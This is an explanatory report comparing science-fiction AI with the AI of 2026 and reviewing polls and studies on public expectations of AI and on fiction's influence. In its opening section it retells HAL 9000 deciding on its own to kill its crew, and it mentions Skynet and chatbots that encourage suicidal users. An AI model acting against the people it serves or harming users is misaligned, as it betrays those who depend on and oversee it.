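# Science fiction's promises, the AI that was built, and how the public's expectations changed

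## What did science fiction promise, and what is AI today?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do what people need intelligence to do. Fiction writers imagined such machines well before engineers tried to build them. The Czech playwright Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in *R.U.R.* in 1920, and over the following century many novels, films and television series featured computers that think and machines that keep house. The field got its name only in 1956, and most of what the public now calls AI is less than ten years old. So nearly everyone who uses an AI system today encountered a fictional one first, and many people still judge real AI by comparison with fiction.

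### Four promises

Four fictional machines often come up in comparisons of science fiction with today's AI: a thinking machine, a robot that does housework, a computer that talks and translates, and an automatic doctor. Calling these "promises" is a little unfair to the writers, who were telling stories, but many viewers came to treat the stories as forecasts.

The best-known thinking machine is HAL 9000, the spacecraft's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL runs the ship, chats with the astronauts in a calm voice, and eventually turns off their life support. Greenbaum (2026) notes in *The '60s Vision Of AI Vs. The Reality In 2026* that nobody orders HAL to kill. Unlike the android in *Alien* (1979), which has instructions to sacrifice the crew if necessary, HAL concludes by itself that the humans are in the way. HAL therefore combines two separate things,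 the ability to reason and purposes of its own. John Gaeta, who supervised the visual effects of *The Matrix*, has called HAL "the first mass understanding that artificial intelligence could exist". *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which began in 1987, had a friendlier thinking machine in Data, an android who serves as a ship's officer.

Rosie, the robot maid of the cartoon series *The Jetsons*, first appeared on American television in September 1962. She sets a demanding standard because she does whatever the household needs, even in rooms the family has just rearranged, and nobody has to program her for the next chore. A dishwasher, by comparison, does one job in one place, and its owner has to load it.

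In the original *Star Trek* (1966), the crew asked the ship's computer questions aloud and got spoken answers. They also had a universal translator, which let speakers of any two languages understand each other immediately. The idea goes back at least to Murray Leinster's 1945 story "First Contact", and it saved scriptwriters from having to show the crew learning each new species' language. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), the hero and his talking AI assistant, Samantha, fall in love.

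The automatic doctor comes from *Star Trek* too. The tricorder, a hand-held scanner, appeared in the first episode to air, and its medical version lets the ship's doctor diagnose a patient within seconds. A physician still had to operate it, but *Star Trek: Voyager* (1995) replaced the physician with a hologram that ran the sick bay.

| Promise | In fiction | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking machine | HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968); Data in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987) | Programs that converse, write software and prove theorems; most experts hold that they feel nothing |
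| Household robot | Rosie in *The Jetsons* (1962) | A humanoid robot on sale to the public, with a human operator who steers it through the harder chores |
| Talking computer and instant translator | *Star Trek* (1966); *Her* (2013) | Programs that hold a spoken conversation; earbuds that translate some languages after a short delay |
| Automatic doctor | The tricorder in *Star Trek* (1966); the hologram in *Star Trek: Voyager* (1995) | No such scanner; in one American state, software that issues a few kinds of prescription |

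The robot in the table is NEO, made by 1X. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) gives its price as $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that 1X planned to deliver the first ones to private customers by the end of 2026. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian magazine article that begins with the Jetsons, describes a day that Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* spent with a NEO. The robot put forks in the dishwasher and folded her sweater, but a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset was steering it the whole time.

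Translation earbuds are further along. Apple's translate nine languages, and Jewiss (2026), in *I Tested AirPods' Live Translation In Japan*, used them to get by for a week in coffee shops and railway stations. Each translation arrived a few seconds late, and he found understanding people much easier than answering them. Cervantes (2026), in *The Timekettle LiveTalk earbuds can play audio, translate, and help you learn*, tried a pair that works with 54 of the roughly seven thousand languages people speak. Egbon (2026), in *How do translation earbuds actually work?*, advises buyers to lower their expectations.

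In the American state of Utah, software from the start-up Doctronic has been renewing prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions since December 2025, from a list of 190 common drugs (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). In October 2026 the state also let a second company's AI write first prescriptions, but only for acne drugs and with physicians reviewing the decisions in three stages (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

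### Language models, chatbots and agents

All of these products are called AI, so the name is nearly useless for telling them apart. JCOTS's *Snapshot* (2025), a brief for Virginia's legislators, uses a typically wide definition of AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Both a translating earbud and a spam filter fit that definition. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a severe critic of the industry, told Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, that the label does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. Most of the AI that has caught the public's attention since 2022, though, relies on one particular kind of program.

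A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to continue it. In training, the program receives a passage with the next word missing and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of being the missing one. The developers' software then compares this guess with the real word and adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be many billions, so that the real word would come out a little more probable next time. This happens an enormous number of times. Afterwards anyone can type in the start of a text, and the model works out probabilities for the next word, picks one, adds it to the text and begins again. After "The patient has a fever and a", the words "cough" and "rash" get high probabilities and "trombone" gets almost none. (Strictly, the units are often pieces of words.)

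A model that continues text well enough can answer questions, write, translate and produce working code, because the best continuation of a question is its answer and the best continuation of a half-written program is the rest of it. Stone compares today's tools with "a fancy version of auto-complete", which fairly describes how the output appears, one word after another, but is a poor guide to what the output can be. Developers also train the model further after this initial training on text. They reward answers that people prefer, and in recent years they have set it large numbers of problems in mathematics and programming, let it write out long chains of working, and reinforced whatever led to a correct result.

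A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with a language model. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are the best known. The company that makes a chatbot chooses its tone, its rules and often its voice, and these choices do a lot to make it seem like a person. Stone mentions its use of "I" and its emotional language. Bender says of the "I", "There's no 'I' inside of this."

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps by using software tools. Harker Aquila's *Agentic AI takes off after 2025*, an article in a school newspaper, explains that a language model predicts words and an agent uses one to act. Someone gives the agent a goal, and the model writes out an action, such as a web search or a command to run a program. Ordinary software performs the action and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write the next action. This repeats until the agent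 finishes the job or stops without finishing it. In the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), Swami Sivasubramanian, who helps lead Amazon's work on agents, described giving a system a "high level goal" and having it break the goal into steps. For a trip to Lisbon, a chatbot can suggest flights, while an agent with access to a browser and a credit card can also book them.

### From 1956 to 2026

Several of the fictional machines are older than the earliest working programs that resemble them, as the dates show.

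- 1956: John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and others hold a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire on "artificial intelligence", McCarthy's name for the subject.
- 1966: Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology publishes ELIZA, a program that imitates a psychotherapist by turning the user's own phrases into questions. *Star Trek* goes on air in the same year.
- 1997: IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beats the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match.
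- 2011: Apple builds Siri into the iPhone. Millions of people begin to talk to a computer, mostly to set timers, send messages and ask about the weather.
- 2017: Researchers at Google publish the transformer, the design on which today's language models rest.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT at the end of November, and for most people this is the first encounter with a language model.
- 2025: The large technology companies start to sell agents in earnest.
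- 2026: Agents take on long pieces of work with little supervision, above all in programming.

AI has recently improved so fast that published judgments of it soon go out of date. When Stone's article appeared, on the last day of 2025, the strongest models already outperformed people on a number of tests of mathematics, programming and finding patterns in large datasets. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind them, told her that their ability to plan was still "at the level of a child", though improving fast. Less than a year later, agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is hard to do without planning, and AI systems have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

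AI has advanced less in physical work than in intellectual work. The strongest systems of late 2026 can settle an open question in mathematics, but no company yet sells a robot that can reliably clean an unfamiliar kitchen. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a task-by-task review of the evidence on robots conducted in February 2026 for the research group Epoch AI, found that robots typically work three to ten times more slowly than people. Of the household chores it examined, only folding laundry and tidying were close to everyday use.

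### Imagining, expecting, hoping and fearing

People arguing about whether AI has lived up to science fiction tend to confuse four things: what someone can imagine, what they expect, what they hope for and what they fear. Seeing a film is enough to imagine the AI in it. Expectations are beliefs about what AI will probably do, and hopes and fears depend on both beliefs and values.

Stone's interviews show that imagining a hostile machine, expecting one and worrying about AI are separate things. Ted Chiang writes science fiction, but he does not expect a hostile machine and says he does not find the argument for one "plausible in the slightest". Bengio takes the danger seriously without claiming that it is likely, and thinks people should not ignore it just because it seems improbable. This is consistent, since people also insure their houses against fires they do not expect. Bender's fears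 concern privacy, the environmental impact of data centres and chatbots that encourage suicidal users, none of which requires a machine like HAL.

Hope and expectation are harder to tell apart, because both can end in disappointment. In 2016 Karlin Lillington's Irish Times column *Inventions still lag 'Star Trek' futuristic technologies* gave a comic list of what fans of the genre had hoped for and what they got: the Fitbit instead of the tricorder, Siri and Alexa instead of the Enterprise's computer, and a vacuum cleaner instead of the robot butler. Most of the list concerns hopes, and a person can hope for a robot butler without expecting one. One item, though, was a false expectation. Lillington recalls that when rumours spread about a secret new vehicle by the inventor Dean Kamen, a number of intelligent bloggers were absolutely sure it was a flying car. It was the Segway, a two-wheeled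 scooter. The distinction matters when reading polls, because a question about what AI is likely to do by some date measures expectation, while a question about how worried people are measures fear, and an answer to one can't substitute for an answer to the other.

People can be impressed by AI without wanting it. A householder who watches a video of NEO folding a sweater may know about the operator and still be impressed that a machine with hands can do this in an ordinary living room. According to Salvador, 1X's rival Figure has reported that its robots completed 56% of their trials at chores such as making beds and folding towels in 30 homes they had never been in, against 9% for a version that had not trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour. The householder may expect that rate to keep rising.

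She does not want one in her house, because during the sessions she booked, a stranger would look at her rooms, and at her, through the robot's cameras. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, is open about this. Компьютерра quotes him as saying that the company cannot improve the product without customers' data. Buyers can have people in the picture blurred and can declare rooms off limits, and a ring on the robot's head lights up while an operator is connected. She may decide that this is not enough. She would tell a pollster that the robot is impressive, that robots will do more in ten years and that she would not like one, and she would not be contradicting herself. If a later NEO did the chores without an operator, that would remove part of her objection, but the robot would still have cameras.

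## How have the public's expectations of AI changed?

Pollsters rarely asked about AI until the late 2010s, and the main American survey series on it began only in 2021. The evidence for earlier decades is indirect and comes mostly from newspapers, which show what journalists thought worth reporting, and from historians of the field.

### Before chatbots

The longest record covers the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million of the newspaper's articles and selected about 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid readers rated each paragraph's view of AI's future on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic. They also ticked any hopes or concerns it expressed from a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs and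 humans losing control of AI. Fast and Horvitz then calculated the share of each year's AI articles that expressed each hope or concern.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the study's thirty years. Coverage shrank after 1987, when interest in the field collapsed in what researchers call an AI winter. It reached its low point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. The complaint that AI was advancing too slowly peaked in 1988, when an article blamed the industry's troubles on its failure to deliver machines that could recognise objects or reason like a human. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI was more than three times as high in the last years of the study as in the 1980s. Journalists wrote less often that AI would make work easier and much more often that it would take jobs.

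Newspaper coverage is an imperfect measure of what the public thinks. Fast and Horvitz checked one of their trends against five years of posts on the online forum Reddit and found that talk of losing control rose there too, but Reddit's users don't represent the whole country either. The readers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years of newspaper coverage, and the researchers counted a concern if even one of three readers had marked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. So the direction of the trend is more reliable than the threefold increase.

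The same decades looked worse from inside the field. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, calls disappointment the main theme of AI's history up to the early 2000s, apart from a short boom in the 1980s. Methods that worked on small laboratory problems repeatedly failed on full-sized ones. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1960 that machines would reach general superhuman intelligence within a decade. When forecasts like his failed, textbook writers stopped promising humanlike machines. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook described the field's aims as making computers more useful and understanding what makes intelligence possible. Disappointment continued after IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as IBM lost billions trying to build a healthcare business on that success.

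During the 2010s, neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models, began to surprise people by doing better than expected in one application after another, from the board game Go to working out how proteins fold. Haigh, who calls language models "engines of bullshit", thinks the revived name "artificial intelligence", familiar from films, leads customers to expect abilities that the programs lack.

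Little of the field's disappointment seems to have reached the public. In the summer of 2017 the pollster Ipsos, commissioned by the manufacturer 3M, asked 14,036 adults in 14 countries what science would achieve in their lifetime. 3M (2018) reported that 64% expected robots in every workplace, 55% robots in every home, 51% flying cars, 41% people living under the sea and 35% people living on Mars. The Star Tribune's *3M survey shows public has hope for science, if others do it* adds that 67% expected a cure for cancer and 26% teleportation. Among Americans, 62% expected robots in every workplace, close to the overall figure, but only 55% expected a cure for cancer, according to Campus Technology's *Non-Scientific Americans Want Kids Getting into Science* (2018).

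These answers deserve some caution, because "in your lifetime" may mean sixty years to a respondent of twenty and fifteen to one of seventy, and ticking "flying cars" on a list takes no effort. They also don't show what people wanted, and a 3M survey a year later found little enthusiasm for robots. *Few Take Actions to Support Science, Annual Study Finds* (2019) reported that 74% would rather have a human assistant than a robot one, and that robots in the workplace made 52% feel afraid rather than excited. According to Seth's *Public Perception of AI* (2024), only 8% in the same survey picked automation, AI and robotics at work as something science should most help with.

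### Concern since 2021

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asks US adults whether the spread of AI through everyday life leaves them mainly concerned, mainly excited or equally both. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives the full series of results.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
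| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change in American concern about AI happened between 2022 and 2023, when the concerned share rose by 14 points. Most of the increase came from the "equally" group, which lost ten points, while the excited group lost five. The concerned share has since stayed between 50% and 52% for four years, and differences that small are within the ordinary error of a poll of a few thousand people.

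Pew also reworded the question after 2021. The 2021 version opened with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", while later versions asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". The new wording probably had little effect on the answers, because those from 2021 and 2022 differed by no more than three percentage points and the jump came in 2023.

Concern about AI is rising among young adults, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), even though the national figure has stayed at about half. The survey question also measures a general mood rather than specific expectations, so a person who expects AI to cure her mother's illness and eliminate her own job could honestly choose any of the three answers.

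Gallup and Bentley University ask people whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% said more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also improved for two years and then fell from 31% to 27%. Among adults aged 18 to 29, the share who said AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, the largest change of any age group, and they went from being less negative than the country as a whole to more negative.

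The Pew and Gallup polls show a similar pattern. Pew's concerned share also dipped after 2023 and came back in 2026, but by only two points, while Gallup's figure moved by eight or nine. One possible reason is that people revise a judgment about AI's effects more easily than a general unease. Someone who found a chatbot useful in 2024 might well have stopped saying that AI does more harm than good and still felt uneasy about it.

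### What the wording does

Max Roser works at Our World in Data, a website that publishes research and data on global problems. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American polls from 2026 to see how much the answers depend on the questions. He included only probability samples, for which pollsters pick people at random, for example from telephone numbers or postal addresses, and excluded opt-in panels, which anyone can join. To show how opt-in polls can mislead, he cited one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3% agreed.

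Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 adults in March for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The other four pollsters used online panels that they or their partners had recruited at random. Gallup surveyed 3,270 people in May, Pew 3,488 in June, the Annenberg Public Policy Center 1,320 in June and July, and Ipsos 2,545 in October.

In all five polls, negative answers outnumbered positive ones. The size of the gap depends heavily on whether the pollster offers a middle answer. The middle answer drew 37% in Pew's poll and 52% in Gallup's, and 9% gave the positive answer in each. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said good and 55% said harm.

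People who answer "equal amounts" in Gallup's poll may lean slightly towards good when they have to choose. Quinnipiac's "good" share is 25 points higher than Gallup's, while its "harm" share is only 16 points higher. The comparison is rough, because the questions differ in more than the middle option and Quinnipiac polled by telephone. Strong opinions were mostly negative in the Ipsos poll, where 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

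The wording of a survey question also changes how partisan views of AI appear. In Pew's survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a gap of seven points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious when asked in September 2026, a gap of 24 points.

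In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Roser infers that most Americans believe there is such a risk. The question measured worry, so his inference goes beyond the data unless "risk" includes very unlikely events.

### From feeling to forecast

Few polls ask the public what AI will be able to do by a given year. The most detailed one so far comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of American adults with those of Anthropic's own staff, who were asked mostly the same questions. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), describes the method. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults between 11 and 23 August 2026, and 1,334 employees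 from every department answered an internal poll in the same month. Respondents saw eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They were asked to estimate when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional, regardless of whether any company would actually use it.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today. They parted over the future.

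| Expectation | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |
| Average share of my working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |

Sacher and colleagues also used an economic model to estimate the US economic growth in 2030 implied by each person's answers. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Even the public's figure is about twice the normal US growth rate, so people who consider themselves moderate about AI may hold beliefs that imply an economic boom.

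In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The public and the staff therefore seem to agree on how automation affects jobs but to disagree about how much automation is coming.

The public sample came from an opt-in panel, the kind that Roser excludes, although Morning Consult weighted it to match the population. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out. Counting them would lower the share of all adults who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 to about a third. The staff see more of the technology than anyone else but also have a stake in its success, and a survey cannot separate the two influences. Still, the public's 39% seems cautious given what AI had already done in mathematics by then. When Morning Consult repeated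 the questions with 7,613 adults in late September, the figure had risen to 44%, the largest change on any question, though one month is too short to call that a trend.

The gap extends beyond Anthropic. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* draws on an August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults and a separate survey of AI experts, and it describes the two groups as far apart in both their enthusiasm and their predictions.

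The polling company YouGov asks Americans twice a year whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) calls this one of the few sources that show how opinion changes over time, because most surveys cover only a single point in time. In April 2023, when YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how likely AI was to eventually become more intelligent than people, no single answer drew more than 30%. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* points to another of the company's results, that twice as many Americans as in 2022 now rate computers as more intelligent than people.

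By 2026 Americans were almost evenly split on whether AI already thought better or worse than people. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, 33% said AI can currently think better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. Compared with the average college professor, 30% said better and 29% said worse.

People judge AI more harshly when asked about a specific task, so someone may well believe that a computer thinks better than a person but prefer a human driver. Americans still thought AI did worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including driving, medical advice and financial advice. The share answering "worse" has fallen, by seven percentage points for driving and five for medical advice, but most of those who changed their minds moved to "about as well" and hardly any to "better".

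### Differences between countries

Most of these figures are American, and Americans are unusually gloomy about AI. According to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans call AI's present effect on society negative and 10% call it positive, with most of the rest calling it mixed. Americans were also more likely than people in any other country in Ipsos' 32-country AI Monitor to think that AI will make their national economy worse. People in Canada, Australia and Great Britain are, like Americans, more nervous and less excited about AI than the rest of the world.

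The divide between emerging and developed countries is older than chatbots. In 3M's 2017 survey, 58% of respondents in emerging countries expected flying cars in their lifetime, compared with 43% in developed countries. For controlling the weather, the figures were 43% and 22%. Seth reports that in a ten-country survey 3M commissioned in the winter of 2023–24, 88% of Chinese and 70% of Brazilian respondents expected AI to have a larger presence in their daily lives, compared with 50% to 53% in the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany and France.

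People in Mexico, South Korea, China and Brazil were the most convinced that AI would change the world, and also the most worried that it would replace them at work. Ipsos found that Americans expect AI to damage the job market, but American workers are less likely than workers elsewhere to think it will replace them personally.

3M's surveys suggest that much of the world grew more excited about AI while Americans grew more concerned. In the countries surveyed, the share of respondents who agreed that AI is an exciting technology rose from 65% in 2022 to 75% in 2023, the year Pew's concern figure jumped. Some of the increase may come from simpler wording in 2023, because the 2022 statement also said that AI affects the respondent's daily life.

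### Which expectations rose and which fell

People expect AI to be more capable than they used to, and sooner. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, so their earlier expectations had been too low. The 1988 complaint that progress was too slow has nearly vanished. In a May 2026 YouGov poll, 71% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow (*Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast*, 2026).

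Most Americans also expect AI to influence their daily lives. Rainie and Anderson (2026) found in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 18% of Americans thought AI already had a heavy influence on their daily routine, and another 45% expected it to within five years. Only 16% thought it would never affect them significantly. By then, 65% had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025, so many were making predictions about a technology they already used.

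More Americans now expect job losses from AI too, though most already did. Gallup found that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, compared with 73% in 2025 and 75% before that. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that 6% expect more jobs. Among adults under 30, the share expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5% in a year.

The expectation that ordinary people will gain from AI has fallen. The clearest sign that people separate AI's success from their own is a monthly index that the news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience began in October 2026, with more than 7,300 online respondents. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that people who expected AI to speed up economic growth outnumbered those who did not by 10 points, while the balance on whether it would create more jobs was 30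 points negative. Growth was the only one of the index's six measures with a positive balance. The others included society, quality of life and support for further AI development. This also helps explain the Ipsos finding that Americans expect AI to make the economy worse, since they think of output when asked about growth, but many of them probably think of their wages when asked about the economy.

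## Does science fiction shape what people expect of AI?

Science fiction comes readily to mind when people think about AI. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 what they first thought of when they heard the term. Almost half gave general answers such as "robots" or "computers". Another 11% named a fictional AI, slightly more than the 9% who named a real product or use, such as Siri or self-driving cars. *Terminator* was the most common title. It is much less clear whether such films change what people believe.

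### Two views of the audience

One view is that dark films directly make the public more afraid of AI and less willing to support it. Most people know little about how AI works, the argument goes, so they get their main idea of it from films in which a computer turns on its makers. Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research published up to 2025, found versions of this view in several theoretical works. Isabella Hermann, for instance, assumes that lay people often confuse fictional AI with the real thing. The specialists who took part in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that popular stories polarise opinion and distract the public from what the technology can do now.

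Lay people often think science fiction shapes expectations of AI, at least those of other lay people. In the British focus groups reported in *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, participants thought that popular culture gives the wider public false and frightening ideas about AI. One participant had probably first come across AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, and had taken it for "a fantasy world".

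Jenny Kitzinger, a media researcher, doubts that science fiction misleads audiences so easily. She and Emma Hughes ran 20 focus groups in Britain, followed by 45 interviews, about genetically modified crops, stem-cell research and nanotechnology. People often brought up science fiction, but many did so as a joke, a criticism or a quick way to make a point, and few treated it as a source of facts. For example, someone who talks about "Frankenstein" crops may object to the company that sells the seed without believing that the crops are like Frankenstein's monster.

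In 2010, after interviewing scientists and policymakers, Kitzinger called the standard complaint about films the "sci-fi alibi", because scientists who blame the public's worries on Hollywood don't have to answer them. This is a good point about how people use the complaint, but it doesn't show that the complaint is false. Kitzinger's participants were also discussing crops and cells, which have no film villain as famous as the Terminator, so the point may apply less well to AI.

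### Surveys of viewers

The best survey evidence for direct influence comes from Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee. In 2015 they asked a probability sample of 1,541 Americans how often they watched science fiction and how much they feared autonomous robots and AI. According to Pintér, people who watched more were moderately more afraid, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex and other demographic traits. About 26% of the sample reported a medium or high level of fear.

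Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found something similar for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They wrote in Good Authority, an online politics publication, that they chose this subject because campaigners for a ban borrow images from popular culture and call the weapons "killer robots". Their 2013 YouGov survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans showed a strong link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons. Viewers of frightening series such as *Terminator* were more likely to oppose them than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

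Yet the survey by Brewer and colleagues at first seemed to show the opposite. The University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020), which announced the first results, reported that 67% of people who frequently watched science fiction supported developing AI further, compared with 55% of those who did not watch it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to say AI would do more good than harm. Brewer found this striking, given how often science fiction films show AI as a menace.

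The two sets of results can both be true because the surveys asked about different things. A person can fear killer robots and still want the government to fund AI research. The questions also measured fear or support for a policy rather than expectation in the strict sense. Researchers have studied fear and policy support far more than what viewers think AI will probably do.

A bigger difficulty is that a link between viewing and opinion does not show which one causes the other. Films may change people's opinions, but people's opinions may also affect which films they choose. Someone who is already fascinated by technology is more likely to watch *Star Trek*, and someone who already distrusts it may enjoy seeing a machine go wrong. A third factor may also cause both. If young men watch more science fiction and also like AI more, fans will look keener on AI than everyone else even if no film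 has changed anyone's mind.

Brewer and colleagues tested for some of this with a statistical model that accounted for gender, age, education, income, party, religious attendance, trust in scientists, reliance on technology and how much people followed technology news. After these adjustments, support for AI differed between people who watched a lot of science fiction and people who watched little by no more than chance could produce. So most of the 12-point gap probably reflects the kind of people who watch science fiction.

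They also surveyed 1,205 of the same people again in the autumn of 2020, which let them compare people who had held the same opinion of AI in March and see whose had changed. How much science fiction people watched did not predict any change in their support for AI, but how often they followed technology news did. People who followed it nearly every day moved about a third of a point further towards supporting AI, on a five-point scale, than people who seldom followed it.

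Repeated interviews largely rule out the possibility that people's opinions determine what they watch, but they can only detect changes between interviews. A woman who has distrusted computers since seeing *The Terminator* at twelve would have given distrustful answers in both March and September, so the study would have recorded no effect.

Fiction may also affect viewers differently, making some more supportive of AI and others less. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science-fiction fans were more supportive of AI than non-viewers, by more than half a point. Among the fans, those who regularly talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues were almost a full point less supportive than those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the mostly favourable news of the time made the menacing films seem exaggerated, while people talk more about the menacing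 ones because they make better stories. These explanations are guesses, and the effects are weak. Together, all the combinations the researchers tested explained less than one percentage point of the variation in support.

### Do people believe what they see?

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. They recruited the sample to match the population in age, education and gender, and asked what AI can do, allowing more than one answer. Half said AI can replace human jobs, but only 19% said it can take over the world, even though a robot takeover is one of the most common plots in films about AI. People who said they got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to say it can take over the world.

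Whether people thought AI on screen was realistic mattered more. Among those who did, 42% said they could develop affection for an AI, compared with 15% of those who thought it unrealistic. These figures leave out people with no opinion either way. The study also reports a link between finding screen AI realistic and believing that AI could take over the world, but that link looks doubtful. The paper calls the difference statistically significant, but the published counts work out at 24% against 19%, a gap that could easily arise by chance between groups of 455 and 175 people.

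A respondent who could already imagine falling for an AI, as the hero of *Her* does, would find that film realistic for that reason, so even the large difference over affection does not show that films persuaded anyone.

The respondents also found some fictional AI more realistic than others. For *Black Mirror*, a television series of separate stories about technology that mostly go badly, 57% found the AI realistic, compared with 35% for the *Terminator* films and 29% for *The Matrix*. In the accompanying focus groups at the University of Texas, which watched clips from *Terminator 2*, just one participant thought an AI doomsday was realistic, and that person expected it to look nothing like the film. Nader and colleagues suspect that viewers set aside the stories they find implausible and learn from the rest. If they are right, *Black Mirror* may have influenced people's expectations more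 than *The Terminator*, even though people remember *The Terminator* better.

### Experiments

An experiment can show whether a film changes what people expect of AI. Researchers randomly assign people to watch either the film or something else, then compare the two groups' answers. Because the assignment is random, viewers' tastes cannot explain the difference. Few researchers have done this with films about AI, and most existing experiments test something smaller than a film.

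Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini had 128 engineering students watch films, read an article about people interacting with robots and then answer questions. About 77% thought that mechanisation would fundamentally transform the world by 2030, and nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. As Pintér points out, the study does not show what the students thought beforehand, and future engineers may well have expected machines to transform the world anyway.

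James Bingaman, Brewer and others gave Americans a text that presented AI either as a tool of progress or as a Pandora's box, and added images of friendly robots or of film villains such as Skynet, the computer in *Terminator* that tries to exterminate humanity. Support for AI was highest among people who received the hopeful text with a friendly image, and lowest among those who received the alarming text with a villain. So fictional images can affect what people say about AI, at least when the text conveys the same message and researchers ask straight afterwards. The study did not test whether the effect lasted.

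Other attempts to change opinions have mostly failed. In a thesis on the framing of AI, Obozintsev found that a favourable message which also addressed popular fears gave people stronger positive emotions, but the messages changed almost nothing else, including opinions. Young and Carpenter found that people were no more hostile to the weapons when a survey called them "killer robots" than when it used the neutral phrase "fully autonomous weapons". Carpenter concluded that campaigners are "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

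One of their results does favour the theory of direct influence. Reminding respondents of science fiction before asking about the weapons made no clear difference across the whole sample, but the link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons was stronger among those reminded. If viewers' tastes explained the whole link, a reminder should not have strengthened it. Films that people saw years ago may matter mainly when something brings them to mind.

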